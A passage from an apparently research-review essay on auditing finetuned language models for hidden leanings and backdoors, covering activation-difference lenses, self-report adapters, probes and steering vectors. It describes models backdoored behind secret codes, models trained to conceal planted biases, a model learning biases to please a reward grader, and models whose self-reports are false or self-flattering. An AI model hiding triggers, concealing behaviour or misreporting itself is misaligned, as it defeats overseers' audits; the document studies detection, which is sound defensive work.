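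Here $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto $\bar{\delta}$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the overfitting account is right, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting its finetuning data and better at predicting ordinary text.

In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with planted false facts, predictions of the finetuning data got worse, by much more than when the team replaced the activations along comparison directions. Predictions of ordinary text improved for Qwen and Llama. They got slightly worse for Gemma, but replacing the activations along comparison directions had a similar effect, so that result is hard to interpret. Overall, the test supports the account for false facts. The team did not run it on the cat or finance models.

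The account also suggests that the lens should fail when the training examples vary in subject, or when encoding the subject all the time would not help the model predict them. In either case, training would not favor a constant trace.

### Diluted and broader training

The team checked the first of these cases by mixing unrelated web text into the finetuning data for three of the false stories. They kept 40,000 documents about each false story and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. Once they had added 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2 on any of the models.

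Mixing can also weaken the behaviour itself, which is a simpler explanation for part of this drop. Mixing in the first 4,000 unrelated documents removed the traces from the Llama model, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false story. That belief weakened less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

With the misalignment models, the team added unrelated chat data instead. The traces again became fainter, but the agent with the lens still outscored the black-box agent with 50 questions, and the models still gave misaligned answers. These models are closer to a broad disposition than the false-fact ones are, so this result is more encouraging for detecting leanings. But the mixtures still contained a high proportion of examples of the planted behaviour. A company that wanted its general assistant to favour a product could add a few thousand examples to a training set of a million, a far lower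 proportion than any the team tried.

The effects of broad training were even harder to detect. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models (trained on huge amounts of text but not yet finetuned) with the chat versions their makers had produced from them, and found no clear trace of the chat tuning. The only exception was one position in a Qwen model, where the lens returned seven Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance", and it is unclear whether these are related to chat. The team did not have the makers' training data, so they judged relevance against a public chat dataset.

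Results for three image-reading models, which other researchers had finetuned on medical, food or satellite pictures, fell in between. The traces were faint, but an agent that had the lens and could ask no questions clearly beat the black-box agent, which could ask 50. The lens agent lost most of that advantage when it could ask five questions. It had often named the right subject from the lens results but then got sidetracked by its own questions, which it could ask these models only in text.

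*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how this line of work began. Slocum was planting false facts in models as practice targets for auditors, and the facts kept coming up in loosely related conversations. A quick check with the logit lens showed that the facts were present in the activations before anyone asked a relevant question, so the models were too easy to audit. Cloud and Slocum warn that narrow finetuning can make a concept unnaturally prominent throughout a model. They also point out that some real products are narrowly finetuned, since companies such as OpenAI let customers finetune models on their own data. A shop that finetunes an assistant only on material praising its own brand might leave the kind of trace that the logit lens detects.

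### Is a faint trace a missing one?

The lens can fail on a diluted model even though the information is still there. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026, a team that includes Minder) shows this by comparing the two models' logits instead of their activations. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after finetuning, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. It found more relevant tokens than the lens at every mixture, including the one with two unrelated documents for each relevant one, and agents that used its results earned higher grades.

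Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 odd biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and then trained to conceal them. A single pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, with "chocolate" ranked eighth. A bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers showed up only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text.

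Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to a subtle product preference, and the result is promising. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of biases they already had. Someone without the list who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out whether the model recommends it too often, warns against it or knows more about it than before.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give reasons to doubt that dilution determines how readable a behaviour is. They trained 61 small models to have one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often, which Minder and colleagues had not controlled for. With this control, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data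 did not consistently change the accuracy of activation oracles. Accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

The method used to instil the quirk mattered more. In their most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues altered part of the data that the original developers had used for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. For the Italian-food quirk, they rewrote existing answers. For every quirk, the resulting models were among the hardest to read with oracles and steering, although the logit lens did comparatively well on the Italian-food one. This is discouraging for detecting commercial leanings, because preference training can shift a model's brand preferences.

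The oracles identified the quirk in only 16% of cases when a model had picked it up from another model's answers, compared with 41% when the model had learned it directly. A developer who trains a new assistant on an older one's answers could unknowingly pass on a leaning this way.

Even narrow, undiluted finetuning does not always leave a trace. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a Llama model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. One bias made the model choose lower doses for Asian patients. They looked for traces much as Minder and colleagues had, using Patchscope on the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages, and found almost nothing related to the biases. This method can detect traces, since it found them in some of Szablewski and colleagues' cake-baking models.

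The overfitting account might explain this, though Wang and colleagues do not test it. They trained the model only on which answer to choose, and they included cases without the relevant patient detail, where the correct choice was the original one. Because the question states when a patient is Asian, the model gains nothing by keeping that idea active all the time. A model could learn to favour coffee machine A in the same way, from thousands of examples in which the user names both machines and the right answer is A. If so, the lens might show very little, even if the model picks A every time.

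### Why the study does not compare leanings with backdoors

Minder and colleagues do not describe any of the four families they tested as having a hidden trigger. The false-fact models treat the false story as true whoever asks, and the word-guessing models readily reveal that they play a game. Without backdoored models for comparison, the 91% figure cannot show that leanings are easier to find than backdoors.

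The method seems better suited to behaviours without a trigger. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first five tokens cannot depend on anything later in the text. A code phrase that comes after that point has no effect on the result. If the phrase falls within the first five tokens of one passage in 10,000, averaging shrinks its contribution by a factor of 10,000. The differences that remain after averaging are those that finetuning causes at the start of any text.

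Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that finetuning had changed their models' activations even before the user's message. Every conversation opened with the same fixed instructions, so each model's activations there didn't depend on what the user asked. Using only the differences between the original and finetuned models' activations at those early positions, they could recover the secret word of many word-guessing models.

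Triggered behaviour could still leave a constant trace as a side effect. Suppose someone finetunes a model to praise coffee machine A whenever it sees a code phrase, and half of the training examples contain the phrase. Coffee machines might then become prominent in the activations on any text, for the reason given in the overfitting account. The auditor would learn what the backdoor is about but not how to trigger it. Goel and colleagues found this pattern with Diff Interpretation Tuning, their self-reporting adapter method, but none of the experiments described here shows it for the Activation Difference Lens.

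A leaning confined to one subject partly shares this problem. In the word-guessing models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured, finetuning had moved the activations three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts. Random web text shows only the weaker change. An auditor who suspects a preference among coffee machines would do better to run both models on text about coffee machines, much as Kocher and colleagues needed Spanish text to find a bias in Spanish answers.

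### Choosing a reference model

All of this depends on having an earlier version to subtract. With open-weight models the natural choice is often the pretrained model, because makers sometimes publish it next to the chat version. Minder and colleagues tested whether it would do. They took chat models with planted false facts and compared them with the pretrained models instead of with the chat models they had started from. The difference then contains two layers of training:

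$$h^{\text{planted}} - h^{\text{pretrained}} = \left(h^{\text{planted}} - h^{\text{chat}}\right) + \left(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{pretrained}}\right)$$

The chat tuning, in the second bracket, did not hide the planted facts in five false-fact models on each of two base models. The traces were somewhat weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. An auditor may therefore not need the exact model that finetuning started from, which is required to recover a finetune by subtracting weights.

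However, the result depends on how strong the planted facts were. They came from narrow finetuning at the very end, and the team take the facts' dominance over the chat tuning as a further sign that narrowly finetuned models are unrealistic. If a maker instead introduced a leaning during the chat tuning, it would be in the second bracket, where the lens found almost nothing to read. If the leaning was already in the pretrained model, perhaps because people online praise one brand more than others, subtraction removes it along with everything else the two versions share.

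Customers of closed commercial models usually get no earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many leading models have no natural reference model. Some tools, including activation oracles, can read a single model's activations, but the group's strongest results generally came from comparing two models. The oracles' scores on the Italian-food quirk varied widely with the training method when they had a reference model, but hardly at all without one.

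## Experiments that ask a finetuned model to describe itself

The Activation Difference Lens gives an auditor a list of words and some exaggerated replies, which the auditor still has to interpret. Asking the finetuned model what its training changed would be simpler. Models usually answer badly, but someone with access to the weights can train them to answer better. In the experiments below, this training often got a model to name a behaviour hidden behind a trigger, but was much worse at getting it to reveal the trigger.

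### Training a model to report its own finetuning

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning, after the "diff", or difference, between a model's weights before and after finetuning. They start with an original model M and finetune many copies of it, deciding beforehand what each copy will learn. Each copy $M_i$ therefore comes with a question $q_i$ and a known correct answer $y_i$, such as "What topic were you trained on?" and "Harry Potter". They then train a single LoRA adapter A that should make every copy give its own correct answer:

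$$\min_A \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(M_i \oplus A,\, q_i,\, y_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}(M, q, y) = -\sum_{t}\log p_M(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding the adapter to the model, and $y_t$ is the answer's t-th token. The loss is small when each copy gives its correct answer a high probability. In these experiments all the copies get the same question and the same adapter, so one can answer "Harry Potter" and another "NBA" only because their weights differ.

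The main experiment used 4,760 finetuned copies, each with a different hidden topic. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. To make each copy, they had another model answer 270 everyday questions as a big fan of the topic, then trained the copy to give those answers when a message opened with "Your SEP code is" and the copy's three secret digits. When the code was wrong or missing, training penalised any departure from the original model's answers. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, finetuning each copy took about 29 seconds and cost about 1.6 cents in computing time, or roughly $77 for the whole set.

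A grader model scored each guess from 1 (hardly related to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). "Artistic Expression" earned a 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions". As a comparison, the team put the question about the training topic directly to each copy without the adapter. They also asked each copy 20 everyday questions and had a separate model guess the topic from the replies. To see whether the adapter had merely learned to deal with SEP codes, they made further test copies whose trigger was a zero-width space, a character that is invisible on screen. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B:

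| Method | Three-digit code | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |
| Direct question | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Twenty questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |

Twenty questions that included the correct code scored 4.73, so the adapter was about as informative as knowing the trigger. More persistent questioning did not reach these scores. An agent built on GPT-5.1 could send 20 messages to both the original and the finetuned model, but it did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions. Its results on Qwen3-4B were still poor with 100 messages.

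This is a large benefit from access to the weights, but the test favors the adapter. All 100 test copies had exactly one hidden topic, and the question assumed this, so the scores don't measure how often the adapter would report a hidden topic in a model that has none. The adapter also needed many training copies. It averaged 2.32 with 36 of them and needed 291 to get above 4.

### The behaviour without the trigger

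Goel and colleagues tried to have an adapter report the three-digit code, but it failed on all 500 test copies. Random guessing would get an average of 0.5 codes right in 500 attempts, so the result is consistent with chance.

If their tentative analogy with a program that scrambles its input is right, the adapter can name the topic just by activating a variant of the hidden behaviour, but it would have to work backwards through whatever part of the network recognises the digits to name them.

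The analogy is limited in this experiment because three digits allow only 1,000 codes. Anyone who knows the opening sentence could try them all, so scrambling would offer no protection. Search could therefore find the code even though self-report failed to reveal it. An auditor who doesn't know the sentence would have to search far more possibilities, but the adapter's answer could help. Kaneko's reconstruction experiment with a search tool depended on knowing which reply to look for, and a named topic narrows the possible replies. Goel and colleagues also suggest combining self-report with search.

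There may be a simpler reason for the failure. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to reply in the same cipher. They then applied an adapter of the same general type as Goel and colleagues'. For seven of the nine, the resulting self-descriptions mentioned at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but they never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, and finetuning had trained the models only to produce replies. Goel and colleagues' secret digits also appeared only in users' messages, so a copy learned to react to them but never had to write them. If this is the main reason, the problem lies partly in how people finetune assistants, and even a trigger that is easy to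 invert could go unreported.

Adapters can also report false triggers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested two kinds of adapter on models with hidden behaviours, such as replying in French whenever a certain token appears. Both kinds often identified the right behaviour but gave a false condition for it, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. An auditor who tests that condition and sees nothing unusual might wrongly dismiss the whole report.

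### An adapter mostly finds what it was trained to find

Goel and colleagues ran a second experiment without any secret code. They finetuned each copy on 100 versions of one invented news event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and trained a new adapter to report the headline. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter's headlines scored 4.22 on average. They also asked the finetuned copy to write a short news story and had another model summarise it, and these summaries averaged 3.65. The adapter's advantage was much smaller than with the hidden topics because an ordinary request already brought out what the copy had learned. An auditor who suspects a preference among coffee machines is in a similar position, since asking for a recommendation will reveal the preference.

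Neither adapter worked on the other's models. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news copies, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on the topic copies, close to the 1.00 and 1.21 from a direct question. Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform training sets. Since neither adapter worked outside its own task, we can't expect either to report a brand preference. Someone would have to build a collection of models with known brand preferences and train an adapter on it.

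The topic adapter's performance also depends on how the model was finetuned. The team trained it only on copies made with rank-1 LoRA adapters. It did equally well on copies made with higher-rank ones, but its average on Qwen3-4B fell to 2.75 when finetuning had changed all the weights. Those copies did have the backdoor, because asking them 20 questions with the code still scored 4.53. Full finetuning doesn't always cause this drop, since the adapter scored 4.58 on fully finetuned copies of Gemma3-4B.

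### More varied training

Shenoy and colleagues tried to overcome the poor transfer with a larger model and more variety. They finetuned 682 models, mostly copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, in eight categories. Some had backdoors, some showed odd habits whatever the subject, and some followed a fixed rule when making a choice, such as always buying the cheapest home. They first trained an adapter to report these behaviours, then trained it further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

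They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and then trained not to disclose them. One behaviour is subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is praising everything, but only when the user works at the AI company Anthropic. An investigating agent could question each model and use one auditing tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, slightly more often than with the next-best tool (53%), and 44% of the time with the best of the earlier tools that use the model's internals. The 59% combines results for broad leanings and for behaviours that depend on a condition.

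With the adapter, a Llama model with 52 planted biases, like the one Kocher and colleagues examined with Diff Mining, described 16 of them in its answers to 100 general questions, compared with two without the adapter. Its answers never stated the aim behind the biases, which was to score well with the automated grader used in training.

These figures depend on what counts as a correct report. Shenoy and colleagues graded the adapters' answers with a prompt that counts "I have issues with response length" as correct for a model that gives overly long replies, even though the answer leaves out whether the replies are too long or too short. By that standard, "I have a preference among coffee machines" would pass without naming the machine. The planted choice rules, such as always buying the cheapest home, are also much stronger than a slight leaning, such as picking A 55% of the time.

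The adapter's larger weakness is that, when applied to a model with none of the behaviours it was trained to report, it tends to report one of them anyway. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an adapter that Shenoy and colleagues had released for Qwen3-14B on eight finetuned versions of that model. They asked each version 100 general questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted the share of questions with at least one correct answer. The share was 100% for a model that adds French phrases when the message contains a French cue, and zero for the one that switches to French at a secret token. At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other behaviour. Retraining the first model with different LoRA settings cut the adapter's success from 100% to 10%.

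An auditor cannot tell from a confident answer which of these situations applies. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore train a separate adapter for every model they audit. They compute a behaviour direction by averaging the model's activations on its own finetuning data and subtracting the average on neutral text. Then they train the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself, and penalise answers that perform the behaviour instead of describing it. With these adapters, models gave at least one correct answer to 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% with the released adapter. Invented behaviours appeared in 29% of all answers, compared with 59% with the released adapter.

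This method requires the finetuning data, or similar data, which an outside auditor may not have. Someone who has the data can also search it for brand names. The adapters' reports sometimes went beyond the data, for example by including a general habit of giving false answers when the examples covered only trivia. But human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the grader model had classed as general in this way.

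One of the eight models had no trigger. Its finetuning had only strengthened a tendency to give thorough answers, so it is the closest of the eight to a model with a mild disposition. Without an adapter, it reported this tendency on 55% of the questions. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter raised that to 72%. The general adapter, which was built to expose striking behaviours, lowered it to 36%, mostly by making the model claim quirks it did not have.

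Adapters are also less effective at revealing behaviours that a model had before finetuning. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, treated each as an original model, and trained an adapter on copies of it. With the adapter, 8% and 10% of the models' answers described the older behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% when finetuning had introduced the behaviour. Without an adapter, no answers described it. So a leaning from a model's earliest training would be harder to bring out than one added by a later finetune.

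### Changes that nobody planned

Every model so far had a behaviour that a researcher chose. A commercial leaning might instead be a side effect of training for something else. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects on safety in 213 finetunes downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They put 1,523 harmful requests to each finetune and its original model, and used a grader model to score how far each answer complied. They then compared the scores in each of 13 categories, such as fraud or malware, to see whether the finetune had become safer, riskier or neither.

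They then trained an adapter to report these changes. At each layer, the adapter receives the original weights' output and the finetune's contribution separately, which should make the change easier to read. They tested it on finetunes by people who had no models in the training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the choices were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". "Most common answer" means always giving the answer that was most frequent in training.

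| Model and category of request | Most common answer | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar category | 65 | 66 | 73 |
| Gemma3-12B, familiar category | 54 | 51 | 61 |
| Qwen3-14B, new category | 48 | 45 | 56 |
| Gemma3-12B, new category | 51 | 47 | 52 |

The adapter leads a fixed answer by at most eight points in raw accuracy. That measure slightly understates the adapter's performance, because a fixed answer never identifies the less common outcomes. On a score that weights the three outcomes equally, the adapter reached 58 on Qwen3-14B in familiar categories, compared with 26 for the fixed answer and 61 for the probe. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these classification results give the adapter no clear practical advantage over a probe. Unlike a probe, however, the adapter can also describe the change in words.

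Of the adapter experiments described here, this one comes closest to looking for an unplanned commercial leaning, and its results are far weaker than those for planted topics. Each question also helped the model considerably by naming the category to report on. For the coffee assistant, the equivalent would be asking whether finetuning had changed which coffee machines it prefers.

### Asking without an adapter

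A customer who can only send messages to an assistant can still ask whether it favours any company. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) give reasons not to trust the answer. They measured the behaviour of twelve models and model settings from six labs in nine evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. To measure giving in, they recorded how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the models to predict their own rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across situations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

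They also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general. If models had special knowledge of themselves, their predictions about themselves should have been better than their predictions about agents in general.

| What the model had to go on | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
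| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Other models' predictions about themselves were an even better guide to a given model's behaviour. The average of these predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with that behaviour when all the models could see the test questions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave. Larger, more recent models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

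Such a theory is least useful for finding the leanings an auditor looks for. If most assistants recommend coffee machines fairly and one does not, an answer based on assistants in general will be wrong about the exception. The answers were also biased in the models' favour. When a high rate was harmful, models given only a bare description estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. An assistant that denies favouring a sponsor may therefore be repeating what assistants normally say about themselves.

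*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment (2026)* found, by contrast, that models that had become broadly harmful after narrow finetuning described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training made them behave better. The effect was strong in models finetuned on trivia and weaker in those finetuned on code. The two findings can both be right, because Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can tell in which situations it behaves worse, which is harder than recognising that its behaviour has become much worse overall. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also found that models can describe some learned behaviours without being trained to do so, but that this ability is specific to a subject area.

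Finetuning four models on records of their own behaviour helped only a little. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviours, but the training also changed those behaviours, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the gains were limited because a rate across many situations is not present in any one of them. A model's answer to one question, by contrast, results from a single computation, and training may be able to connect a report to that computation. If they are right, a rate such as "I pick A 55% of the time" is especially hard for a model to report, even though adapters can get models to name strong habits.

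### A ban that models follow but do not list

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) tested whether a model can report a rule it has learned to follow. Agarwal finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned by imitating its own recipes, with substitutes for the five ingredients. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each banned ingredient it left out. Neither kind of training mentioned a ban.

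On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists with none of the five banned ingredients rose from 4% to 90% after imitation training and 92% after reinforcement training. Agarwal also asked the models to list the ingredients they would use, then any that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid. The original model named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients as ones to avoid, while the trained models named 0.16 and 0.07.

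The original model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 reflects coincidence more than self-knowledge. The trained models probably scored lower because training also made the names of the banned ingredients less likely in any context. When asked what a professional chef would put in the dish, the original model named at least one banned ingredient 93% of the time, and the trained models did so 36% and 14% of the time. Adding 20 examples of the model correctly describing its ban, about 2% of the imitation data, left the reporting score at 0.16.

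A commercial leaning might not have this problem, because finetuning a model to recommend machine A makes it more likely to name A. But a leaning against a rival could, because a model trained never to recommend machine B might also fail to mention B when asked which machines it avoids.

Agarwal then checked whether the activations contained the information missing from the reports. Probes at four layers were used to predict, before the model wrote a recipe, which of the five ingredients it would omit. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that ignores the activations and always gives the more common outcome for each ingredient. The probe therefore gained at most 6.4 percentage points, and even that may have nothing to do with the ban. Nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, and a probe could predict the absence of soy sauce just by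 recognising a Scandinavian salmon dish.

Only 19% of the recipes that Agarwal used to test the probe lacked garlic. A model that omits all five ingredients from 90% of dishes must omit garlic from at least 90%, so the probe's labels do not seem to come from a model that was following the ban. Agarwal does not explain the mismatch. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether probes can find a learned constraint.

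On the same dishes, the model's answer to "what ingredients would you personally use?" predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any probe. But listing ingredients for a dish is very close to writing the recipe, so the model is showing the behaviour more than describing it. An auditor of the coffee assistant can similarly ask it to choose between the machines repeatedly, instead of asking whether it has a favourite.

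## How reliable probes, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features are

Most of the experiments so far relied on an earlier version of the suspect model or on a large collection of specially trained copies. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders can work on one model alone, so they are the obvious choice for an auditor who has only the weights. But probes and sparse autoencoders mostly detect what varies between texts, and a leaning that is always present may hardly vary. A backdoor's effect does vary, but only an auditor who already has the trigger can observe this. Steering doesn't depend on such variation, but the auditor has to guess the behaviour first.

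### What the auditor has to supply

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses probes that give each text a score w·h, where h is the activation at the text's last token and w is a direction chosen to separate texts with a property from texts without it. One of the properties is whether a Yelp review is positive, which anyone can label by reading the review.

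Training a probe to detect a hidden behaviour requires labels for the model's state, which the auditor doesn't know. An auditor who has the coffee assistant's code phrase can get two clean groups by running 500 shopping questions with the phrase and 500 without it. If the auditor doesn't have the phrase, all the examples are "off". If the assistant leans towards machine A all the time, all the examples are "on", and more questions won't change that. The auditor could instead separate the replies that recommend A from those that recommend B, but the probe would work equally well on a fair assistant, which recommends A half the time.

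| Tool | What the auditor supplies | Difficulty with a constant leaning | Difficulty with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of both states | One model has no "off" examples | "On" examples require the trigger |
| Steering vector | Contrasting texts or replies | Someone has to suspect the product | Someone has to suspect the payload or have the trigger |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large sample of text, then an interpretation of the features | The leaning may not become a feature | The sample has to contain the trigger |

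### A leaning in two dimensions

Two coordinates are enough to show the problem, although real activations have thousands. Suppose a leaning adds the vector v = (0, 4) to every activation, and a backdoor adds v only when the trigger is present.

| Text | Fair model | Model with the leaning | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 6) | (1, 2) | (1, 6) |
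| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | (3, 3) | (3, 7) |

For any probe direction w and any two texts i and j,

$$w\cdot(h_i+v)-w\cdot(h_j+v)=w\cdot(h_i-h_j)$$

The leaning adds the same amount, w·v, to every score, so the gaps between texts don't change. An auditor who sets the probe's threshold using this model's own activations will also set it w·v higher, which cancels the shift. The auditor can't tell from the leaning column alone that the second coordinates should be four lower. An auditor who also has the fair column can subtract it from the leaning column to get (0, 4).

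Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes the backdoored case as

$$a_{\text{finetuned}}=a_{\text{base}}+\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\,v+\varepsilon$$

where the indicator is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and ε stands for the other effects of finetuning. With the trigger, the auditor can recover (0, 4) from the backdoored model alone, by comparing its last two columns. Without the trigger, even a perfect reference model shows nothing.

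Finetuning can occasionally shift a model's activations so much that the planted subject is recognisable without subtracting the base model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes one such case, a small Gemma model finetuned on all its weights.

The constant shift is a simplification, but some finetuned models come close to it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including one that trained the model to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer. They trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along one line. For the model trained to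 be safe, the logit lens mapped this direction to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with "clarinet". A single trained vector also worked at least as well as the adapter at getting the model to identify itself as risky or safe.

A taste for risk is similar enough to a commercial leaning to make the two-dimensional example plausible. However, the comparison ignored the vectors' lengths and signs, so it shows that the direction was constant but not whether the amount was. In image generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) replaced a finetune's input-specific changes with their average and measured how much of the effect remained. The average closed 62.5% of the gap to a model tuned on an image-preference score, but only 30.8% of the gap to one tuned to render text.

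In the same experiments on Gemma, Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose riskily after a trigger and safely otherwise. They added it at the final token of every prompt, and it produced the right behaviour on nearly all new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, and that the trigger's tokens happen to carry something related to risk. When they restored the original attention queries at the final token, the backdoor stopped working. An auditor with a reference model could therefore find a constant shift in a model that misbehaves only after a trigger. This could help auditors detect such backdoors, but it also means that a constant shift doesn't prove a constant leaning.

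### When steering vectors fail

An auditor who suspects a preference for A can build a steering vector from one reply that favours A and one that doesn't, so steering doesn't require the model to have an "off" state. However, the vector often fails to have the intended effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions, added it while the model answered 500 others, and measured whether the intended answer became more likely relative to the alternative. It did on average, but for about a third of the questions the vector made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

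None of the seven prompt formats tested was clearly better than the rest. Vectors from different formats for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. More data would probably not have helped, because a fresh sample of 200 to 500 examples already gave almost the same vector.

Steering worked better when the differences from individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector. An auditor can measure both before steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same work, Braun (2025) concludes that one straight direction is too simple a description of many behaviours. The evidence comes from one older model and multiple-choice questions, so the exact failure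 rates may not carry over to current assistants.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found another predictor of steering success, based on how often the logit lens's top token at a given layer is the correct answer. Across 24 controlled pairs of concepts and five models, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could raise the probability of a target word. For naming a continent, this rate was about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For identifying whether a number is odd or even, it was below 0.05, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01.

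Steering sometimes failed even when the information was present. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover the answers to more than 70% of prompts in each of five groups, from arithmetic to geography. The logit lens recovered none, and steering there had no effect. An auditor who sees no effect from steering at the middle layer should therefore try later layers before drawing a conclusion.

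The choice between two coffee machines ends in a product name, so it may be one of the easier cases. But Billa tested only one-token answers, and the strong correlation depended on giving every concept the same number of possible answers and a consistent prompt format. Without those controls, the correlation fell to 0.18, which was not statistically significant. An auditor comparing real products will rarely have sets of answers this uniform.

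Successful steering is also weak evidence that a model has a leaning. If a vector built from handwritten replies makes the assistant recommend option A more often, the auditor has learned only that the model can represent a preference for A, which a fair assistant can also do. The vectors in the Activation Difference Lens are more informative because they come from what finetuning changed.

### The best direction for reading is not the best for changing

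Researchers often build a probe and then steer with the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this is sensible on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for two properties: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They compared a range of directions,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, Σ_W describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the direction is simply Δμ, the usual steering vector. As λ gets smaller, the direction avoids coordinates that vary a lot within each group.

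Suppose the two groups' averages differ by (1, 1), and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. With λ at zero, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1/9, 1), which puts little weight on the noisy first coordinate. This direction is a better probe than (1, 1) because the groups' averages are 1.05 standard deviations apart along it, compared with 0.63 along (1, 1). But steering along it hardly changes the first coordinate, where the groups' averages differ as much as in the second.

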